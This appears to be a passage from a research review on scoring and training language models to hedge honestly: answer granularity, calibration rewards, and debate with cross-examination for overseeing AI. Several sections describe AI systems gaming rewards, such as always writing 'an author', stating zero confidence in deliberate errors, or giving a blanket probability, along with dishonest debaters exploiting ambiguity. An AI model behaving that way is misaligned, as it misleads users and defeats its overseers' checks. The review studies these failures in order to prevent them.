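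With ordinary decoding, accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because the models rarely gave any. With DRAG, the gain was close to 20 points. PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two Google models tested, was wrong on half of the questions with ordinary decoding. Telling it to admit ignorance reduced errors to 35–37%, but it then abstained on about 20% of questions. With DRAG, errors fell by a similar amount, the model abstained on only 7% of questions, and 20% of its answers were correct but coarse. By these figures, the share of correct answers at the finest level fell from about 45% to about 37%, so DRAG sometimes removed correct details.

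### Scoring a date by what it rules out

The GRANOLA score depends on an answer's position in a list, so a list with an extra level in the middle changes the value of every coarser answer. Ellinger and Groh instead score dates and places by how much they reduce uncertainty. If U₀ is the uncertainty before the answer, U the uncertainty that remains after it, and U* what would remain after the finest possible answer, the information gain is

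G = log(U₀/U) / log(U₀/U*)

For dates, uncertainty is the length of time the answer allows. Ellinger and Groh start from a window of 1,000 years and treat a day as the finest answer. A correct year therefore has a gain of log(1,000)/log(365,000), or about 0.54. The gain is 1 for a correct day, 0.73 for a month, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. The full score, called utility, equals the gain if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model gives no answer.

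Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day someone was born, 95% sure of the year and 99.9% sure of the century. The table gives the expected score of each answer under three rules.

| Answer | Accuracy alone | Gain, with no penalty for errors | Full utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Year | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Century | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Scoring answers on accuracy alone favours the century, which gives the reader very little information. Scoring them on information gain, with no penalty for wrong answers, favours the day, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. The full utility favours the year.

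In this example, the year is the best answer for any penalty between about 0.25 and 6.8, not just a penalty of 1. With a smaller penalty the model should guess the day, and with a larger one it should give only the century.

As with abstention on short questions, an answer is worth giving only if its probability of being right is above a threshold. Here the threshold is 1/(1 + G), which is 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. A less informative answer therefore needs a higher probability of being right to be worth giving.

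This scoring also gives a speaker who knows the truth a reason to be precise. The car company's spokesman, who is certain of the date, would score 1 for "on 3 March 2021" but only 0.54 for "in 2021".

The incentive to be precise disappears if the records are too coarse. Ellinger and Groh count a date as wrong if it is more precise than the one in Wikidata, because they cannot verify the extra detail. If Wikidata gives only a year, a model that correctly names the day scores −1. If that rule were used as a training reward, it would teach a well-informed model to give dates no more precise than Wikidata's.

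### Training on what a model's answers have in common

Ellinger and Groh used this utility to evaluate models, not as a reward for training them. They trained each model to imitate targets built from its own answers. For each question about when or where a well-known person was born or died, they sampled 20 answers, found the most specific value that at least 16 shared, and rewrote suitable answers to state it, keeping the model's wording where possible. If at least 16 answers named a usable date or place but fewer than 16 shared any one value, they used "I don't know" as the target.

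The targets reflected how consistent each model was. The smallest model, LFM, which has 1.2 billion parameters, received 89 targets that named a day and 748 that read "I don't know". Gemma, with 31 billion parameters, received 1,318 and 105 respectively.

A few more targets came from GRANOLA-EQ. For these, Ellinger and Groh supplied the correct answers at each level and checked whether the model rated each one more probable than 20 wrong alternatives. The target was the finest answer that passed, provided all the coarser ones also passed.

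The next table shows average utility, multiplied by 100, on questions about people the models had not seen in this training. A model that never answered would score 0. For the "best single level", Ellinger and Groh took the untrained model's answers and shortened any that were finer than one fixed level, such as the year. They chose the level that gave the highest score on the test itself, which makes this a demanding comparison.

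| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: trained | Dates: best single level | Places: untrained | Places: trained | Places: best single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM (1.2 billion parameters) | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral (3 billion) | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen (9 billion) | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma (31 billion) | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

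Training helped the three smaller models on questions about both dates and places. They also scored higher than the best single level in all six comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear only for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places.

Accuracy can be misleading. Shortening LFM's dates to the century made 87% of them correct, compared with 56% after training, but the two versions had almost the same utility, and both were barely better than giving no answer.

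The gains depend heavily on the penalty for errors. Without it, all four models' scores for places fell after training, and Ministral's dropped from 43.9 to 11.1. Qwen's score for dates also fell slightly. In these cases the benefit came from avoiding wrong answers, and the amount of correct information in the models' answers fell.

A control experiment with LFM suggests that the agreement between answers mattered, not just the extra training. Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single answers it had produced, rewritten in the same way but without making them coarser, and its utility for dates fell slightly from −73.5 to −75.6. Training on targets based on agreement raised it to 3.5 on the same questions.

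DRAG needs 20 sampled answers for every new question. On dates, it did worse than training did for the three smaller models, but on places it did better than training for Ministral and Qwen.

### Why Gemma gained less

Gemma's score for dates rose, but shortening its original answers to the year would have raised it almost twice as far above zero. Its score for places fell slightly, possibly by chance. Instructing Gemma to give a broader answer when unsure of the details raised the places score to 33.0 without any training.

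Gemma often repeated the same mistake, which was part of the trouble. All 20 of its answers gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898, as did the trained model, but he was born in 1893. On questions set aside to check the method, Gemma's targets for dates had an average utility of 26, compared with 45 for Ministral's and Qwen's. Requiring all 20 answers to agree would have raised Gemma's figure to 36 while still covering 86% of the questions. Ellinger and Groh kept the same threshold for every model and did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

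The weakness was more serious on other subjects. Ellinger and Groh tested the models on four kinds of GRANOLA-EQ questions that had been excluded from training: who wrote a work, whom someone married, who owns something and which record label represents a musician. They ranked correct answers above abstentions, abstentions above wrong answers, and the finer of two correct answers above the coarser one. A language model judged correctness and granularity.

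| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training | Trained answer preferred | Untrained answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 6.8% | 38.3% | 45.8% | 3.8% |
| Ministral | 11.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen | 20.3% | 52.8% | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemma | 25.4% | 36.2% | 14.1% | 46.6% |

All four models gave more correct answers, but Gemma lost far more comparisons than it won. It abstained on about half of these questions before training and on fewer than 3% afterwards. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons it lost, it had replaced an abstention with an error. Very few of its training targets said "I don't know", which may have taught it to answer almost everything.

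On all three test sets that Ellinger and Groh used for other subjects, each trained model was more likely to give a coarser answer where the untrained model had been less confident. The effect was largest for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ, where the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high for the least confident quarter of answers as for the most confident quarter. For LFM on SimpleQA, they were only 1.3 times as high. One would expect this pattern from honest imprecision, since a model that was vague merely to stay safe could be just as vague when it was sure.

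### When "an author" beats a name

Some of the new answers were not useful. Ellinger and Groh compared them with sentences anyone could write without knowing the answer, such as "was written by an author" or "was married to someone". They counted these generic sentences as correct and applied the same ranking.

| Model | Beat the generic answer before training | Beat it after training | Lost to it after training | Tied with it after training |
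|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 6.8% | 33.0% | 61.9% | 5.1% |
| Ministral | 11.5% | 34.4% | 63.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | 20.3% | 32.8% | 48.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma | 25.2% | 31.8% | 63.9% | 4.1% |

Training made every model more likely to beat the generic answer, but each still lost more often than it won. The ranking places any true statement, however uninformative, above an abstention. A model rewarded for winning under this rule could therefore do well by always writing "an author".

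Qwen's ties suggest that it had moved some way in that direction. Before training, none of its answers tied with the generic ones, but afterwards more than a third of its correct answers gave the reader no more information than the question did. The training examples may be partly responsible. About three-quarters of the targets taken from GRANOLA-EQ were at the coarsest level in their list, because the models did not reliably recognise the finer answers.

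A score based on information gain would not have this flaw. "Some time in the last thousand years" has a gain of zero under the utility for dates, so it scores no higher than giving no answer. But Ellinger and Groh could calculate that gain only for dates and places. For authors and record labels, they had only an ordering of the answers, and an ordering does not show which answers have zero gain.

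### Replacing doubtful details in longer texts

A model writing a biography may have high confidence in some claims and low confidence in others, so Goren and colleagues treat each claim separately. In their method, Selective Abstraction, the model rates its confidence in every claim of a finished draft. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, rates its confidence in each, and keeps the most specific one that reaches the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim. It then turns the remaining claims back into prose.

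They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. For each threshold, they measured the share of unsupported claims and the share of the original information that remained. Replacing doubtful claims produced 20.7% less error than deleting them on biographies and 13.2% less on the other questions, averaged over the levels of information that both methods could reach. The largest improvement was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Ordered steps were also somewhat better than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, with average improvements of 7.1% and 8.3%.

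One example is an account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak by the model gpt-oss-120b:

| Confidence threshold | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 90 | 13.7% | 83.3% |
| 98 | 5.6% | 47.5% |

A strict threshold can remove nearly all the useful information from a text. In a smaller model's biography of the film director George Cukor, a threshold of 98 left only 18% of the information. The edited text included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Of the claims that remained, 17% were still unsupported, because the model had assigned high confidence to some of its mistakes.

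*Factuality on Demand* lets the user choose the level of accuracy and deletes doubtful details instead of making them less specific. Its developers trained Mistral-7B on 3,302 examples, then asked it for biographies of 183 other people with a minimum share of correct facts.

| Share of correct facts requested | Untrained model, without the request | Untrained model, with the request | Trained model |
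|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% of answers complied | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for accuracy did not help. Training did, but the trained model still failed to meet a request for 80% accuracy more than four times out of five. It complied most often with the strictest request, possibly because it then stated so few facts that all of them could be correct. The developers measured informativeness by counting facts, whether true or false, so an exact date counted the same as a century.

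### Putting the higher price into training

Selective Abstraction edits text after a model has written it, and *Factuality on Demand* trains by imitation. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) comes closer to rewarding a model for detail. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, where level 1 is the finest. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

In the first of two training stages, the model answers each question, then learns to give a finer answer if it was right or to say "I don't know" if it was wrong. If it has already given the finest answer, it learns nothing from that question. In the second stage, the researchers use the reward to train the model to prefer higher-scoring answers.

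They took 1,000 questions from GRANOLA-EQ and 2,000 from two sets of questions with several correct answers, such as which awards Barack Obama has received. For those 2,000, a longer list counts as a finer answer, which makes sense because each extra award is another claim that has to be true. In the padded explanations of security decisions, by contrast, each extra fact made the claim weaker.

Training Llama-3.1-8B with the special reward raised its accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Ordinary training on the finest answers alone reached 71.5% and 58.0, which is most of the gain in accuracy but less than half of the gain in informativeness. On one of the sets with several answers per question, the model trained with the reward found 17.4% of the correct answers, up from 8.9%, with no loss of precision.

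The model also abstained more. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. Cohen and colleagues thus show that rewarding detail need not produce many exact guesses, at least when errors are penalized.

Their scale, however, gives coarse answers high rewards. If the levels for a birth date are day, year and century, correct answers earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the year still has the highest expected reward, at 0.62 compared with 0.58 for the century. But if the model were only 90% sure of the year, the century would be the better answer. Under Ellinger and Groh's utility, the year is better than the century unless the model's confidence in the year is below about 77%. Whether such a reward discourages vagueness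 therefore depends on how steeply it falls as answers get coarser.

### How fine is an answer, and for whom?

Setting that slope is easiest for dates, which have fixed lengths, and harder for places. Ellinger and Groh counted how many cities in their own data each region, country or continent contained, which gives a country a gain of 0.51. In one audit, their software interpreted only 21 of 25 answers about places correctly. An AI coding tool helped them find and correct errors in how the software had interpreted hundreds of saved answers, and a person checked the cases the tool flagged. These corrections changed whether Gemma appeared to have gained or lost from training on places.

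Most other answers have no agreed scale. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) could place only 17.6% of their test answers using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They also note that an earlier benchmark, built from Wikidata, treats Mexico as more specific than Colombia.

Their alternative, Granuscore, uses a model that represents general concepts near the centre of a space and specific ones further out. It correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question, and 84% of pairs from any questions. When Ellinger and Groh compared it with human judgments of whole answers, it matched only 58% of the verdicts on pairs that people could order, while a word count matched 64%. Combining the two raised agreement to 70%. People also found the task hard, since two annotators initially agreed on only 68% of pairs.

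Rewarding length as a sign of detail would encourage padding again. Cohen and colleagues suspect their model learned something like this. In 13% of the 200 mistakes they examined, the model's answer was much longer than the original model's.

Even a perfect scale would not determine how useful each step is to the reader. Suppose the rules on reporting faults changed on 1 January 2021, and the regulator wants to know only which rules applied to the car company. The year is then as useful as the exact date, but the exact date scores nearly twice as high under the utility function. A regulator deciding which cars to recall might need the exact date.

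The starting window raises the same problem. "In the twentieth century" scores 0.18 as the birth date of a film star, although most readers would have assumed it. If the window covered only the twentieth century, that answer would score 0 and a correct year would score 0.44 instead of 0.54.

Mandelkern and a co-author make a similar point about human guesses. Someone asked who will win the Republican nomination can say "Trump", which is more informative, or "Trump or DeSantis", which is more likely to be right. The better guess depends on how much the speaker values being informative and being right. Ellinger and Groh's utility function gives conflicting alternatives such as "A or B" the same −1 as a wrong answer, even though they can be a useful partial answer.

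A higher reward for detail can also encourage guessing. When Ellinger and colleagues applied Granuscore to answers from six models, the wrong answers were finer on average than the correct ones. Rewarding finer answers would strengthen this tendency if the penalty for wrong ones were too small. The fixed penalty also doesn't depend on how wrong an answer is, so it is the same for a date that is off by one day as for one that is off by 300 years.

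Coarse answers can be guesses too. Yona and colleagues note that a model could answer "Russia" when asked where someone was born just because the name sounds Russian. If such guesses were right 70% of the time, they would score about 0.05 on average under the utility for places, slightly more than "I don't know". The reader would learn something from the guess but couldn't tell it from an answer the model knew.

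## Making hedges checkable with probabilities and follow-up questions

A hedge can warn readers that an answer is a guess, but only if models hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, a Qwen3-Next model and two generations of Gemma. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms. One form included all the necessary details, as in asking which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The other left out the key name ("Of which tribe was this chief?"), so the model had to ask who was meant or guess.

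Two raters labelled the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between. Nobody asked the models how confident they were. The table shows the share of answers labelled as hedged.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Key name missing | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Both forms together | 11.1% | 24.7% |

Hedges were a weak signal of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers, and 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. If a reader saw one right and one wrong answer, each chosen at random, and guessed that the more doubtfully worded one was wrong, they would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

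When the name was missing from a question, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time. They got 52% of their remaining answers wrong, but hedged those errors about as often as their errors on complete questions. The models mentioned the missing context or said who they assumed the question was about in only 27 of the 471 answers.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often errors sounded certain, because the raters' middle category included words such as "likely" as well as plain statements. The raters also agreed only moderately when they first scored the wording, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

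A missing hedge matters because readers take plain statements as confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed people trivia questions with the opening words of a model's answer. When the answer began plainly, people chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it began by expressing certainty. When it began by expressing doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

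### What training does to expressed doubt

It is hard to find studies that count a model's hedge words both before and after training with a verifier. Even *ClaimDiff-RL*, which penalizes hedge phrases, doesn't report how often the model used them before that training. Related measurements mostly suggest that training makes models sound more certain.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. The totals can be compared only within a row.

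| Model family | Ordinary chat model | Trained to imitate reasoning | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

In the Qwen families, the models trained only to imitate reasoning already answered nearly everything, so reinforcement learning is not needed to explain the drop. The DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning was also more accurate on the questions that both versions answered, so some of its additional answers may have been justified.

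Rewarding only correct answers also pushes a model to shift probability toward its likeliest answer. Suppose a model accurately gives A a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance. If it answers in those proportions, it will be right 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 70% of the time, so training favours always answering A, and the model's answers no longer reflect the chance that B is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its confidence match its accuracy less closely.

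Training on human preferences discourages hedges more directly. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. They also tested a reward model, which predicts human ratings and supplies the reward in such training. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers expressing certainty 0.82 and answers expressing doubt −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models and found that all of them still scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer.

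### Scoring "70%" when nobody can score "probably"

To score a hedge, a checker must know how much doubt it expresses. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean a confidence of 30% or 70%. A speaker who says "probably" and turns out to be wrong can claim to have meant a lower confidence than the listener assumed.

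One wrong answer doesn't refute a stated probability of 70% either, but a checker can score that probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. The next table shows the penalties for someone who is 70% sure of a claim.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
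|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty here, and the same is true for any belief p, because

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The speaker's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

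Giving a probability of 50% always results in a penalty of 0.25, which is (p − 0.5)² more than the expected penalty for honestly reporting a belief of p. The difference is only 0.01 for someone who is 60% sure, but 0.16 for someone who is 90% sure. The car company's spokesman, who knows the date of the first warning, would add the full 0.25 to his penalty by giving the true date a probability of 50%. A check for false statements alone would not penalize him for saying "possibly".

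The formula also shows what a reader loses when a speaker replaces a number with a word. Suppose everyone agrees that "probable" covers 51% to 81% and takes it to mean 66%. If speakers' beliefs are spread evenly over that range, the rounding adds an average of 0.0075 to the penalty. If a speaker means 51% and the reader understands 81%, the added penalty is 0.09, twelve times as much. Disagreement about what a word means can therefore raise the penalty far more than rounding does.

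### Experts who prefer words

People choose words over numbers more often when they want to persuade. In Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, 500 senders saw the share of red balls in a box and told receivers how likely they were to draw a red ball. Senders were free to lie. Half of them wrote one message with an exact percentage and another with a word from a list, such as "improbable", then chose which they would rather send. The other half chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range.

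| What earned the sender money | Chose a word over a number | Chose a range over a number |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 14% | 22% |
| A high guess | 35% | 51% |
| A low guess | 40% | 54% |

The similar results for ranges suggest that much of the appeal of words is their imprecision. If the true chance is 57%, saying "66%" is a lie, but saying "probable" is defensible. When senders wanted a high guess, 26% of their numbers were more than 3 percentage points too high, compared with 49% of their words. Thaler and colleagues converted the words into numbers using each sender's estimate of how other people would interpret them.

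When senders wanted to persuade receivers, the receivers' guesses were off by an average of 12.9 points after a number and 26.1 points after a word. When senders wanted accurate guesses, the errors were 2.5 points after a number and 8.7 points after a word. Telling receivers about the sender's incentive made no measurable difference to how they interpreted words.

In a second experiment, 145 social scientists described the results of real policy studies to government policymakers. They chose words rather than numbers 13% of the time when paid for the policymaker's accuracy, and 41% of the time when paid for convincing the policymaker that the effect was large. The incentive to persuade raised the effect they reported by 13% when they gave numbers and by 49% when they used words.

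Requiring numbers therefore removes an excuse for exaggerating, but some people exaggerate anyway. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason not to, though it may not outweigh what they gain by persuading. Suppose raising the stated probability from 0 to 100% is worth g to a speaker, measured on the same scale as the Brier penalty. The speaker then does best to overstate their belief by g/2. If g is 0.2, someone who is 70% sure would say 80%.

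### Training models to state probabilities

A language model in training has no incentive to persuade unless the reward creates one. But if the reward scored only the model's stated probabilities, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by combining the Brier score with a reward for being right:

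reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p². This is 0.81 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, 0.25 for one that is 50% likely, and zero for a deliberate error. So the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

Some proper scoring rules fail here. A logarithmic penalty, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberate error with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0.

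Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to a penalty for wrong answers. With a fixed penalty, a model learns to answer only above one level of confidence, but some readers need more certainty than others. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead averages over many such thresholds. Suppose a reader relies on an answer if its stated probability q is at least t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain from a right answer is q − q²/2, and the average loss from a wrong one is q²/2. Doubling these figures gives Damani and colleagues' reward.

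Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They also trained it on mathematics problems.

The table gives accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, with larger groups given more weight. If a model is 80% confident in every answer but right only half the time, its calibration error is 0.30.

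| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
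| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term greatly reduced calibration error and hardly changed accuracy on similar questions. On other subjects, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. An error of 0.21 is still large and would mislead someone who took the model's probabilities literally.

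A blanket hedge could also achieve a calibration error as low as the 0.03 on HotpotQA. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and said "62%" after every answer would have almost no calibration error, but its probabilities would never identify the doubtful answers. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model and 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Most of the trained model's improvement therefore came from no longer being overconfident, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

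Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty helped less than changing the reward. The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which fell only to 0.34 when the researchers gave it the same instructions to analyse its doubts. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

This reward does not discourage coarse answers. The retired engineer who is 60% sure of the day, 90% sure of the month and 99% sure of the year would have expected rewards of 0.36, 0.81 and 0.98 for honest reports, so giving only the year would have the highest expected reward. Either the question has to fix the level of detail, as the exact reference answers in HotpotQA do, or the reward has to be higher for more specific answers.

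Other researchers have applied the Brier score differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses it to train the probabilities a model assigns to each possible statement of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) has a model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its prediction. The model in *SanSi* (2026) chooses from fixed options, and its reward for each choice is reduced by the probability it gave that option. In three training runs, its accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.3% to 72.6% from ordinary supervised training, and its calibration error was lower in all three.

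### Turning numbers back into hedges

Readers may still prefer words to numbers, and a model can choose words that match a probability someone has already checked. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. Another language model then replaces the scores with suitable hedges and revises the text to read naturally.

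The training mainly aims to make the scores match the model's own uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues estimate from how consistent the information is across its repeated answers. This is different from matching its accuracy. The scores from the model that always gives "62%" may match its average accuracy, but they don't show which answers it is unsure of. The reward also includes terms for correctness and for matching accuracy.

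The model must also predict what share of its scores will be close to those estimates. If it predicts 50% and the true share is 80%, the prediction's accuracy is 1 − (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.91. Among answers whose scores match the estimates better than average, training gives more weight to those with more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. In human comparisons, the final wording beat the strongest alternative method 96% of the time on average.

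Hedge words are kept out of the reinforcement learning because such training tends to settle on a few phrases, and the usual measures do not penalize repetition. This also lets developers change the wording for different readers without retraining the model. If they keep the scores, a checker can grade the number behind each hedge. The estimates can still mislead, because a model that repeats the same mistake in every answer will seem certain of it.

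### Asking what a claim meant

A probability can be scored only if people agree on what would make the claim true. For example, "There is a 90% chance that the company learned of the fault in good time" is as hard to check as the same claim without the number. Someone has to ask the speaker what "in good time" means, preferably before the speaker knows which meaning would suit them.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a way to make hedges checkable in debates. Two debaters defend competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers want to use such debates to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but they tested the rules on people, using physics questions among others.

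Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. Barnes and Christiano responded by making both sides list their claims and object to each other's, then continuing the debate on just one disputed claim. But a debater could still make an ambiguous statement early on, wait to see which part of the argument came under attack, and then choose the meaning that suited it.

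Suppose the car company tells the regulator, "Our checks found the fault in March," and, "We wrote to every owner within two days of finding the fault." If the regulator challenges the first claim, the spokesman says that "finding" means receiving the first warning on 3 March. If the regulator challenges the second, he says that it means the laboratory's confirmation on 18 May. Each claim is true under the meaning he gives it, but neither meaning makes both claims true.

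The remedy is cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which claim the debate went on to examine.
3. The opponent can quote the copy's answers to the judge.

If the copy's answer is "3 March", the company wrote to owners 78 days after finding the fault, and the second claim is false. If the answer is "18 May", the first claim is false. If the answer changes from one time to another, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can copy a language model mid-conversation. A regulator could try something similar with people by asking two company officials separately what "finding" meant, before either knew which claim was in dispute.

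Cross-examination does not stop a debater from making true claims that are misleading together, as in the company's statement about its laboratory. To address this, Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters argue about which answer is better, given everything said in the round.

They also found that debaters need a scoring rule when they state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. One debater says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 each time the claim is true but loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator's expected net loss is about 8.6.

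Evidence that cross-examination works in practice is limited. Barnes and Christiano developed it through trial debates, and later tests of cross-examination itself are hard to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a proposition is true or false. It also describes later experiments on debate in general, including one in which debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 in their place.

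Even perfect answers to such questions would not expose every false argument. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without knowing more about the factors. Both claims are exact, and the dishonest debater can explain them consistently without knowing which is false.
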